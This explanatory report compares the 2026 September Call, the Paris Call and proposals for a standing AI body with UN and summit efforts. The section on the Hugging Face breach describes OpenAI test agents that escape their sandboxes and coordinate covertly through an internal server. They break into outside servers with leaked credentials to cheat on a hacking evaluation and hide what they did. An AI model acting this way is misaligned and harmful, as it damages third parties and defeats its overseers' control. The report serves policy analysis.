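# Western leaders' initiatives for international AI controls, compared with the UN and the AI summits

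## What happened in 2026 and what is being compared

In the autumn of 2026 a group of presidents and prime ministers, most of them from Western countries, began pressing for international controls on the most capable AI models. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, opened the campaign on 21 September with a short appeal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (the September Call). On 9 November governments and AI companies signed a second text in France, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Canada wants a permanent international body. Britain hopes to take AI standards to the 2027 G20 meetings, according to Libnanews's *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

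These plans compete with other approaches to the same problem. The United States prefers to control the technology itself and to work with partners it trusts. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a recurring meeting of all member states. Since 2023, governments have also met at AI summits, where states and companies make voluntary promises. The main disagreements are over who needs to take part and how binding the promises should be.

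### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The models that meet this definition change as the technology advances, so any rule for frontier models needs someone to keep deciding which models it covers. Much of the worry in 2026 concerned models running as agents. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes agents as software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot waits for questions or instructions.

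Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, uses almost the same definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Loss of control can be more or less severe. An agent that escapes a test for two weeks is much less serious than a system nobody can ever shut down, and the Panel does not predict that the severe kind will happen.

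Independent evaluation means having a model tested by qualified people who do not work for its developer. Companies still carry out many safety assessments of their own products, as UN India's *AI explained* points out, which leaves governments relying on the companies' word. Incident reporting means that companies tell governments, or one another, when a system has done something dangerous or nearly done so. Airlines and hospitals have long worked this way. The argument for sharing reports across borders is that no single company or country sees enough failures to recognise every pattern.

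Verification means checking, by methods other states can trust, that a company or state is keeping to what it agreed. It differs from evaluation, which measures what a model can do. Verifying an agreement might require establishing that a country has halted a training run as it promised, and then convincing that country's rivals. A government could be very good at testing models and still have no way to do this.

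### Clubs, universal forums and summits

A club is a group of states that agrees on rules among its members first and may admit others later. One example is the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In May 2023 its leaders, meeting in Japan, started the Hiroshima AI Process, which by October had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The text of the Paris Call, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Hiroshima Process first among the efforts it builds on. Clubs can move quickly because few members have to agree, but outsiders follow their rules only if they choose to or have to in order to trade.

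A universal forum is a body open to all states, such as the UN General Assembly and the processes it creates. Because every state is heard, the outcome has a legitimacy that a smaller group of states can't give it, but any state can also try to delay the work or dilute it. At a voluntary summit, a host government sets the agenda and invites other governments, usually along with companies and researchers. Those who attend may sign a statement or make pledges, and the agenda for the next summit is up to the next host.

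All of this can happen at once. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of the UN's opening week in September by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, found coalitions of like-minded states operating alongside both the UN's new universal processes and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Actual initiatives also mix the types. A small group of leaders started the September Call, but any other leader may endorse it, and it asks UN member states to explore a new institution. Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, which is more typical of a summit.

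What these meetings produce varies in force:

- A **declaration** is a political text. Leaders who sign one stake their reputations on it, but no court can hold them to it.
- A **standard** is an agreed, detailed way of doing something, such as testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. It starts out voluntary and gains force when a law or a large customer demands it.
- A **standing body** has staff and a mandate, and keeps working between meetings. Some rest on a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors global finance and whose name Canada's proposed "technology stability board" echoes, does not.
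- A **treaty** binds the states that ratify it in international law, and usually takes years to negotiate.

States can combine a treaty with a standing body. In the nuclear field, the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets the obligations and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends the inspectors. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) saw a similarity between the leaders' push and the early nuclear treaties in their Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. So far the similarity is one of ambition, since the September Call and the Paris Call are both declarations.

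### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform where developers share AI models and data.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when the company was training several research models it did not intend to release. It ran their agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant to keep many of them away from the internet and from each other. The agents got round both restrictions by leaving messages for one another on an internal server that stored software packages, then using that server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the server in early July did not grasp its significance. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages,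 and testing resumed.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on a task rarely gave up. By 8 July they had a new message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved set. Some looked for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July one found Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and within two days agents were running commands deep inside Hugging Face's systems. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". The effort did not improve the agents' scores.

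Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the scale of the breach, drawing on OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on the 19th, and the company went public about its part on the 21st. That day, Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that the models had broken in to cheat on an evaluation.

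OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data and called the episode a "warning shot". Its lesson is disputed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* stresses that no human directed the individual steps, and that agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The Panel accepts that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, but is more troubled by how companies now train agents, which it thinks can leave them with aims nobody gave them and a readiness to hide what they do. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that this account treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and sets aside the familiar remedy of corporate liability.

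OpenAI's own account contains evidence for both sides. The missed signs in May and the reduced safeguards look like ordinary negligence, which national courts and regulators know how to handle. It is harder to blame negligence for agents in separate runs finding one another and pooling their discoveries. If training tends to produce such behaviour wherever it takes place, other governments have a stake in how a foreign company trains its models. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked outside systems during testing. This slightly favours the Panel's view, although carelessness at all three companies would produce much the same evidence.

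### Warnings from inside the companies

Some employees of frontier AI companies were already asking for international action. In July, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

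On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) sets out Coxon's reasoning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers see the danger and carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

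Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The figure is a personal estimate that cannot be checked against past cases, but it carried political weight because of Hubinger's job. By 10 September, Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) was describing demands for stronger rules in the United States, the European Union and the UN.

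### Why leaders acted in September

The best evidence of motive predates the launch. In an interview published on 16 September as Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. Warnings from the chiefs of the largest American AI companies had prompted him to contact colleagues abroad, and the General Assembly the following week offered a place to meet them. The warnings therefore explain much of the decision to launch the initiative, which was timed to fit the UN calendar. The interview does not mention the breach, but the breach clearly shaped the text of the September Call. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that got past testing safeguards and into other people's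 systems.

American policy was another reason the leaders acted. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the admission that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. In September several leaders and their aides told Zeff and colleagues that Washington was reluctant to deal with the risks. This is their own explanation for acting, and it makes them look good, but the June order makes it easier to believe.

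The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database.

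### Who is "Western"

"Western" describes the people who led these initiatives, from Norway, Finland, Canada, France and Britain, but not everyone who signed. The leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed the September Call at its launch. France and Britain were not among those first signatories. Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call. Neither the United States nor China signed either call at launch.

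Counts of supporters vary by date and source. At the launch on 21 September, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission. For the Paris Call, the Government of the Netherlands listed nine states on 10 November, while *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı), drawing on a Canadian statement, listed six.

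### Timeline

- **May 2023:** G7 leaders start the Hiroshima AI Process.
- **October 2023:** The G7 publishes the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **May 2024:** Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the third summit, in Paris.
- **26 August 2025:** The UN General Assembly establishes the Scientific Panel.
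- **September 2025:** More than 200 public figures call for AI "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).
- **February 2026:** India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
- **12 June 2026:** The United States orders Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models.
- **June 2026:** G7 leaders discuss AI at Evian, France.
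- **6–7 July 2026:** Dates the United Nations set for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva.
- **July 2026:** AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face breach.
- **26 August 2026:** OpenAI publishes its technical report on the breach, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one.
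- **8 September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- **21 September 2026:** Støre and Stubb launch the September Call, and the Scientific Panel releases its brief on the breach.
- **23 September 2026:** The Security Council meets on frontier AI risk.
- **9 November 2026:** Governments and companies sign the Paris Call.
- **12 November 2026:** Britain and Norway agree to cooperate on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
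- **December 2026:** Signatory lists and negotiations are still changing.

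## The leaders' case: the September Call and the Paris Call

Støre, Stubb and their allies point out that a frontier model built in one country can do harm in many others, so a government that regulates only its own companies cannot fully protect its own people. The companies say that competition keeps them from slowing down alone. The leaders believe that the governments with the most power over those companies, above all the American one, have failed to step in. They conclude that willing countries should agree now on what they can and let the others join later.

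Good evidence supports the point about borders. Australian law did not obviously apply to how OpenAI trained or tested the agent that got into Australia's government health database. The Paris Call, in the text the Government of the Netherlands published, makes the broader point that no "actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization" can manage all these risks alone.

The leaders' complaint about the great powers is more open to dispute. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he heard the American president saying that "the only thing that matters is beating China in the competition". That is Støre's paraphrase of a rival position, and it leaves out the June order that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The US government did act on a frontier risk in that case, so the more accurate complaint is that it acted for itself, without consulting the countries it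 cut off.

On the day of the launch, an interviewer at NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call changes. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that the question was fair, then said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had. He saw no other solution when a few companies in a few countries lead the research.

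Micaelsen's answer explains why a small country would try diplomacy. It also shows why the plan is difficult, because rules that other countries agree on can affect those few companies only through public pressure, access to markets or the companies' own consent. In September the leaders relied on pressure. By November they had obtained some consent, after making concessions in the wording.

### How the group formed

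Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he texted Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, asking him to join, and that Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland, and Macron's government was urging the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. Støre and Stubb had published their two-page text by Monday 21 September. Støre later spoke to the reporters from Ottawa after a day of meetings with Carney.

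These details come from the participants, who had an interest in showing how readily their colleagues agreed. Older documents confirm that Norway and Canada were already close on the subject. In March 2026 their ministers signed a joint statement, posted on the Norwegian government's website, regjeringen.no (2026). They planned to explore working together on frontier models with "safety and responsibility as a foundational design principle".

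Safety was only one reason Norway and Canada had begun working together. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026) presents their March agreement as a matter of digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run its digital services without depending on suppliers it can't control. Karianne Tung, then Norway's digitalisation minister, wanted "robust options" in AI and language models, developed with trusted allies. The American order in June showed how quickly a foreign government could take such options away. So at least two coalition members had wanted more say over the technology they buy before they asked for more control over its risks. The two aims are compatible, but a government that wants its own capable models may be less keen on limits once it has them.

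Støre and Stubb also worked fast, and had 20 countries' support for a text less than two weeks after Coxon's resignation. No treaty body could have managed that. The text was brief and general, as it had to be for 20 governments to approve it so quickly.

The two sponsors described their aim slightly differently. According to the press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, Stubb said people could compete over AI, cooperate on it or withdraw, and that cooperation was right. The Norwegian version of the quotation, in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, replaces "withdraw" with "slow development down", so Stubb would be rejecting what many of the worried researchers wanted. Støre said that development of the most advanced models had to go at a speed that let people keep control, which implies slowing down if they start to lose it. The signatories included neither remark as a request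 in the September Call, and they did not ask anyone to slow down.

### What the September Call asks for

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland begins with the benefits of AI, then turns to the risks, citing the summer's incidents and warnings from scientists and executives. The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and be developed and used in line with international law. They then made separate requests to companies, governments and UN members.

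They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Access matters because an evaluator who can only question a finished product learns much less than one who can examine a model with its safeguards off.

The strongest word in the document, "mandatory", appears in the request to companies, which cannot pass laws. A testing rule in a company's own protocol binds staff only as long as management keeps it. The leaders did not ask governments to make testing a legal duty, even though many of the signatories head governments that could propose such a law at home.

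Testing before release would also have done little to prevent the incident that most clearly shaped the text, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Stronger isolation of the test environment or a working alert system might have stopped them, but the September Call mentions neither.

Governments and regional organisations are asked to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The promise of access for all regions probably helped to bring in Kenya and South Africa. It complements an earlier line in the text about not widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

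However, governments can only share incidents they know about, and the leaders did not explicitly ask companies to report incidents to them. The Australian case suggests why this matters, since the government there was itself the victim and still depended on OpenAI to explain what its agent had been doing.

The leaders' most ambitious proposal, addressed to the UN's members, is also their most cautiously worded. They say member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. These thresholds are stated levels of model ability at which extra safeguards or consultations are meant to begin.

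Those verbs are all modest. States could explore creating an institution without ever creating one. An institution that enables verification might only supply methods and leave the checking to others. If a model crossed a threshold, convening states would only bring governments together to talk, and the country hosting the company would still decide whether to stop a training run. The leaders set no threshold and did not say who would detect that a model had crossed one.

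Some accounts made the proposal sound firmer than it is. Stanciuc, writing about the Dutch government's release of the text, described a body that would "verify compliance". Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen printed a summary from the news agency NTB in which the institution would summon states that cross the limits, as a court would. Stubb himself went further than his own text. In the Finnish press release, he encouraged UN members to act so that the world would have such bodies, leaving out the text's language about exploring them. His remark is good evidence of what he wants, but the text's softer wording is a better guide to what 20 governments would accept.

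The coalition's members wrote the text among themselves but left the largest task, building the institution, to a universal forum where the United States and China can both object. Canada's proposed stability board would create a standing body by a different route.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI and campaigns for stricter limits, wanted more. In its *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls leaders made at the UN for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

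### Who signed in September

The 22 signatories at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later and may have counted Finland twice by including every name except that of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Alternatively, another country may have joined overnight.

Eighteen of the signatories were heads of state or government. Three foreign ministers signed for their countries, a weaker form of support. Eight of the countries belong to the European Union: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other European countries are Norway, Iceland and Moldova. Canada and Australia also joined. The remaining seven are Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, so about a third of the coalition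 came from outside the West.

That spread helps the leaders answer the charge that rich democracies were writing rules for everybody else. It adds less to their influence over the technology, because none of the 20 countries is home to one of the most advanced AI companies. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, nevertheless said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement through the G20.

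France's absence is the most surprising, since Macron had helped bring the group together. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentions it in the headline, and France is also missing from Stanciuc's list. A plausible reason is that Macron preferred to lead his own effort. His government was already working on the Security Council, and seven weeks later he hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call.

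The September Call stayed open to leaders of other countries, so France or others could have signed it later. France did support it indirectly by signing the Paris Call, which names the September Call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also signed the Paris Call. This support is weaker than signing the September Call itself, and it doesn't commit the four governments to exploring a new institution.

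### The meeting of 9 November

Macron held his meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. He wrote that about fifty people took part, in Paris and by video, including heads of state and government, the chiefs of the largest AI laboratories, and researchers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among those who joined remotely. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), citing Agence France-Presse, reports that Stubb also joined by video.

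Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also attended, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, so the agreement leaves out two of the largest American developers and every Chinese one. Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from all" on his priorities, which can't be right if "all" includes Bessent. Bessent's attendance shows that the US government was willing to listen, and his seniority suggests it took the meeting seriously, but the United States made no commitment that other governments could hold it to.

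The main novelty of the Paris Call was that companies signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier models, both signed a text that lists loss of control among the risks to evaluate, but Google did not sign. Hugging Face signed four months after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Some of the other signatories are less relevant to AI controls, such as Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. The number of companies that signed is therefore a poor measure of how much of the frontier the Paris Call covers.

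### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

In the September Call, leaders made requests of other people, whereas in the Paris Call, governments and companies made promises about their own conduct on evaluation, accountability, and alerts. Those promises vary considerably in strength, often within a single paragraph.

Policymakers, researchers and developers committed to establishing a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". It would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment. The signatories thought the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the measurement network), which links government AI testing bodies, could make methods and results easier to compare across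 countries.

They also agreed to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This is more specific than anything in the September Call, and a useful repository would be easy to recognise. But the signatories did not say who decides what is sensitive. A company or government would have good reason to withhold a finding that a model can help someone make a weapon, so the public repository could end up holding mostly reassuring results. The signatories wrote only that the repository "could encompass" test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.

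The section on accountability contains the firmest sentence in the document. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, under official oversight and with independent evaluation by third parties. But the standards are those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so the commitment is only as demanding as the standards an authority has set, and where none exist there is nothing to comply with. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the nearest authority is the American government, which did not sign, although other countries where they sell their products could also set standards.

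Developers also made promises in the Paris Call. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. This commitment is unconditional, but it sets no date and names no recipient. They were much more guarded about outside testing. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives a few chosen testers access for a few days could keep that promise without changing anything. The September Call had asked for "sufficient access to assess risks", but the Paris Call contains no such phrase.

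The shutdown promise goes further than the September Call. Developers committed to fail-safe mechanisms that can halt the models they control, "including during training and internal use". That wording covers the circumstances of the OpenAI breach, which took place before any customer was involved. The promise does not extend to copies of a model that other people have downloaded, because the company does not control them. The text also gives restrictions and pauses, alongside full shutdowns, as examples of such mechanisms. The developers did not say what would oblige them to use these mechanisms. OpenAI could have stopped its agents in July, but its monitoring raised the alarm too late.

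The developers were more lenient about open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. They acknowledged the risk that people will strip out the safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that weakens the part of a model responsible for refusing dangerous requests, but they promised no particular remedy. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of open weights for research and innovation. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models and Hugging Face hosts them, so firmer language might have meant fewer signatures.

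The developers recognised the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring, and reporting lines that protect internal researchers. They said they were committed to "working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight. Policymakers recognised the need for liability laws that clarify who is responsible after large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The stated purposes are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. Tucker and colleagues had accused the UN's Scientific Panel of neglecting liability, but the policymakers did not propose a law either.

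The Paris Call describes policymakers, researchers and developers as "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and calls rapid alert systems essential. Its wording on arrangements is weaker, as the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing ones. That would mean agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about serious ones between companies, between governments, and between companies and governments. The signatories also recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Including companies fills a gap in the September Call, which had left them out of incident reporting.

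Governments made their clearest new promise on whistleblowers, committing to offer secure and confidential channels to employees and others with reasonable grounds to worry about systemic risks. People who use the channels should not have to fear legal action or reprisals at work. A government can keep that promise by passing a law and opening an office, but the law's reach would be limited because most people with inside knowledge of OpenAI or Anthropic work in the United States. The French or Canadian government could receive their warnings more easily than it could protect their jobs.

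The differences between the two texts are easiest to see side by side.

| Subject | September Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Leaders ask companies to make it "mandatory" | No specific promise |
| Outside evaluators | Should have "sufficient access" | Developers support them "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | No request | Developers commit to them, including in training |
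| Serious incidents | Governments should share reports | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting |
| Whistleblowers | No request | Governments commit to confidential channels |
| Capability thresholds | Crossing one should bring states together | No mention |
| New institution | UN members should "explore" one | No promise, beyond exploring a mechanism for incidents |

When the companies joined, the coalition gained promises about shutdown and disclosure that only developers can make, but the text no longer included mandatory testing, access for evaluators or thresholds. The companies may have insisted on these cuts, or the governments may have wanted a different kind of document. The first explanation is likelier, because the softest wording is in the paragraphs about developers.

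### The published versions and their signatories

Governments published slightly different texts of the Paris Call. In the Dutch version, the participants agreed that results were urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also includes "verification", but the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) ends at risk management.

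A drafting accident seems more likely than a Canadian objection. Carney wants an international body to set norms and constraints, so he had little motive to remove verification. The Canadian page is time-stamped 1.40 pm. If that is Ottawa time, it is almost an hour earlier than the French page, and Canadian officials may have published an earlier draft. They updated the page that evening without adding the word.

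The omission also matters less than it seems to. The Dutch text, which is the fuller version, mentions verification only once, in the summary of what the participants agreed was urgent. The signatories called for quick results in verification there, but none of the commitments that follow mention it.

The lists of signatories differ more. Canada's list has six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's list also includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and four civil-society supporters that the Dutch list omits: LawZero, the safety organisation of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; SaferAI; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French institute for international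 relations.

The Canadian government said the declaration was open to new endorsements and that it was updating the list, which explains why the number of countries grew. Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list, might have withdrawn or been left off by mistake. Recent reports can also give an outdated count. Stanciuc reported six countries on the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch government had posted nine.

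It is too early to describe the signatories of the two calls as a single coalition with a settled programme. Of the 24 countries that had signed at least one of the texts by 10 November, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both the September launch list and the Dutch list for Paris. The other 15 September signatories, including Germany, Spain, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, had not signed the Paris Call by then, though some may have agreed with it but not attended the meeting.

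### CeSIA's objection and the reply

Stanciuc reports that the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety group, called the Paris Call too weak. According to the report's own summary, the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

The text supports CeSIA's conclusion, since it contains no deadline or penalty. No signatory is responsible for building the common framework or the repository, so if neither exists in two years, it will be hard to say who broke the promise. The text also sets no shared limits, so one company can release a model that another would hold back as too risky, and both can say they have honoured the declaration. Each developer also decides when outside evaluation is "appropriate". Not every safety group agreed with CeSIA, though, since LawZero and SaferAI endorsed the text.

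Micaelsen's remark about the September Call, that there is no other choice, is one possible reply. It is honest, but it would excuse almost any declaration, even an empty one.

A better reply is that the companies have publicly promised strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, so any government can make up for the text's lack of hard limits by adopting a standard. If Britain or Japan required a shutdown test before a training run, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to call the requirement unreasonable. The promises also give journalists, investors and employees something definite to ask about, such as whether a company can halt a model during internal use. And a text with hard limits might never have won the signatures of two leading American developers in seven weeks, especially while their own government stood aside.

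According to this reply, the Paris Call is worthwhile as a first step but weak as an agreement. It makes national laws easier to pass, but it doesn't oblige any government to pass them. It also adds nothing to their force, since a law binds any company that sells in the country, whether or not the company signed the Call. CeSIA is right about the document, but the leaders may still be right about its use if some of the signatories go on to write standards at home. Whether companies keep voluntary promises of this kind is a separate question with a longer record.

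### After Paris

The earliest follow-up was between Britain and Norway. On 12 November Micaelsen and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, signed the joint statement of intent that the Cabinet Office published. Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, are to share good practice in testing and evaluation, with help from the two countries' cybersecurity agencies, and to exchange knowledge about what advanced systems can do. This applies the Paris commitment on evaluation on a small scale, between bodies that already have staff. The ministers also planned to look for ways British and Norwegian initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums, which gives Norway an opening to work with Britain on its G20 plan.

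The statement is as weak as the texts before it. It "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law", and the ministers committed only to "explore" various areas, including the joint development and use of military AI. Neither call rules that out, since the September signatories asked only that AI comply with international law. But other governments will have noticed that two advocates of control were planning new military uses of AI in the same week.

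Urke (2026) reports in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that Norway's government was working on a new AI safety strategy by October, while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. The article's headline includes a remark that it is hard to know how much to regulate a technology, and another version of the headline quotes a fear of falling even further behind. Støre will have to settle this debate in Norway while he argues for international controls.

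His next regional platform is the Nordic-Baltic Eight, an informal group of the five Nordic and three Baltic states, which Norway chairs in 2027. All its members except Sweden and Lithuania signed the September Call at launch, but only Norway and Finland were on the Dutch list for the Paris Call.

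## The case for a standing body: Canada's stability board and Britain's G20 plan

The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common testing framework and a public repository but put nobody in charge of either. Advocates of a permanent body see this as the basic defect of a declaration. Ministers turn to other work, and nobody has the job of noticing that a promise has lapsed. The staff of a standing body can keep following up on promises and revise its rules as the models change.

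British experience gives the argument some support. Rishi Sunak's government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute has outlasted his premiership. Andy Burnham, a successor from the rival party, gave Sunak credit for it and called it "a global asset" in a speech to MPs on 30 November, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the Labour MP Byrne (2026). But the institute has needed only one government to keep paying for it. An international body would need several governments to keep paying and to keep sending officials senior enough to make commitments for their countries.

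### What Canada has proposed

Mark Carney was comparing AI with banking before the autumn campaign began. In June, after the American order that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, he told reporters in Ireland that the episode showed the danger of relying on a few powerful systems. The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* describes his comparison to the links between banks in 2008. This is a good argument against dependence but a weaker one for a safety board, because the June disruption came from a government order that model testing would not have prevented.

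By mid-September Carney was arguing for a worldwide "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the board with G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to the Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), and had raised AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. The news agency paraphrased him as saying the board would "evaluate AI models for testing" before their release, which could mean that the board's own staff would run the tests, or only that they would decide which models need testing.

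These remarks left open which countries would join. A G7 board would include the United States but not China, while a G20 board would include both, as well as Russia. Carney and Solomon also did not settle whether companies would have seats, who would pay, or what would happen if the board found a model dangerous and its developer still wanted to release it. The last question matters most because a board that can delay a release is a regulator, and no government has yet offered to give a foreign body that power over its own companies.

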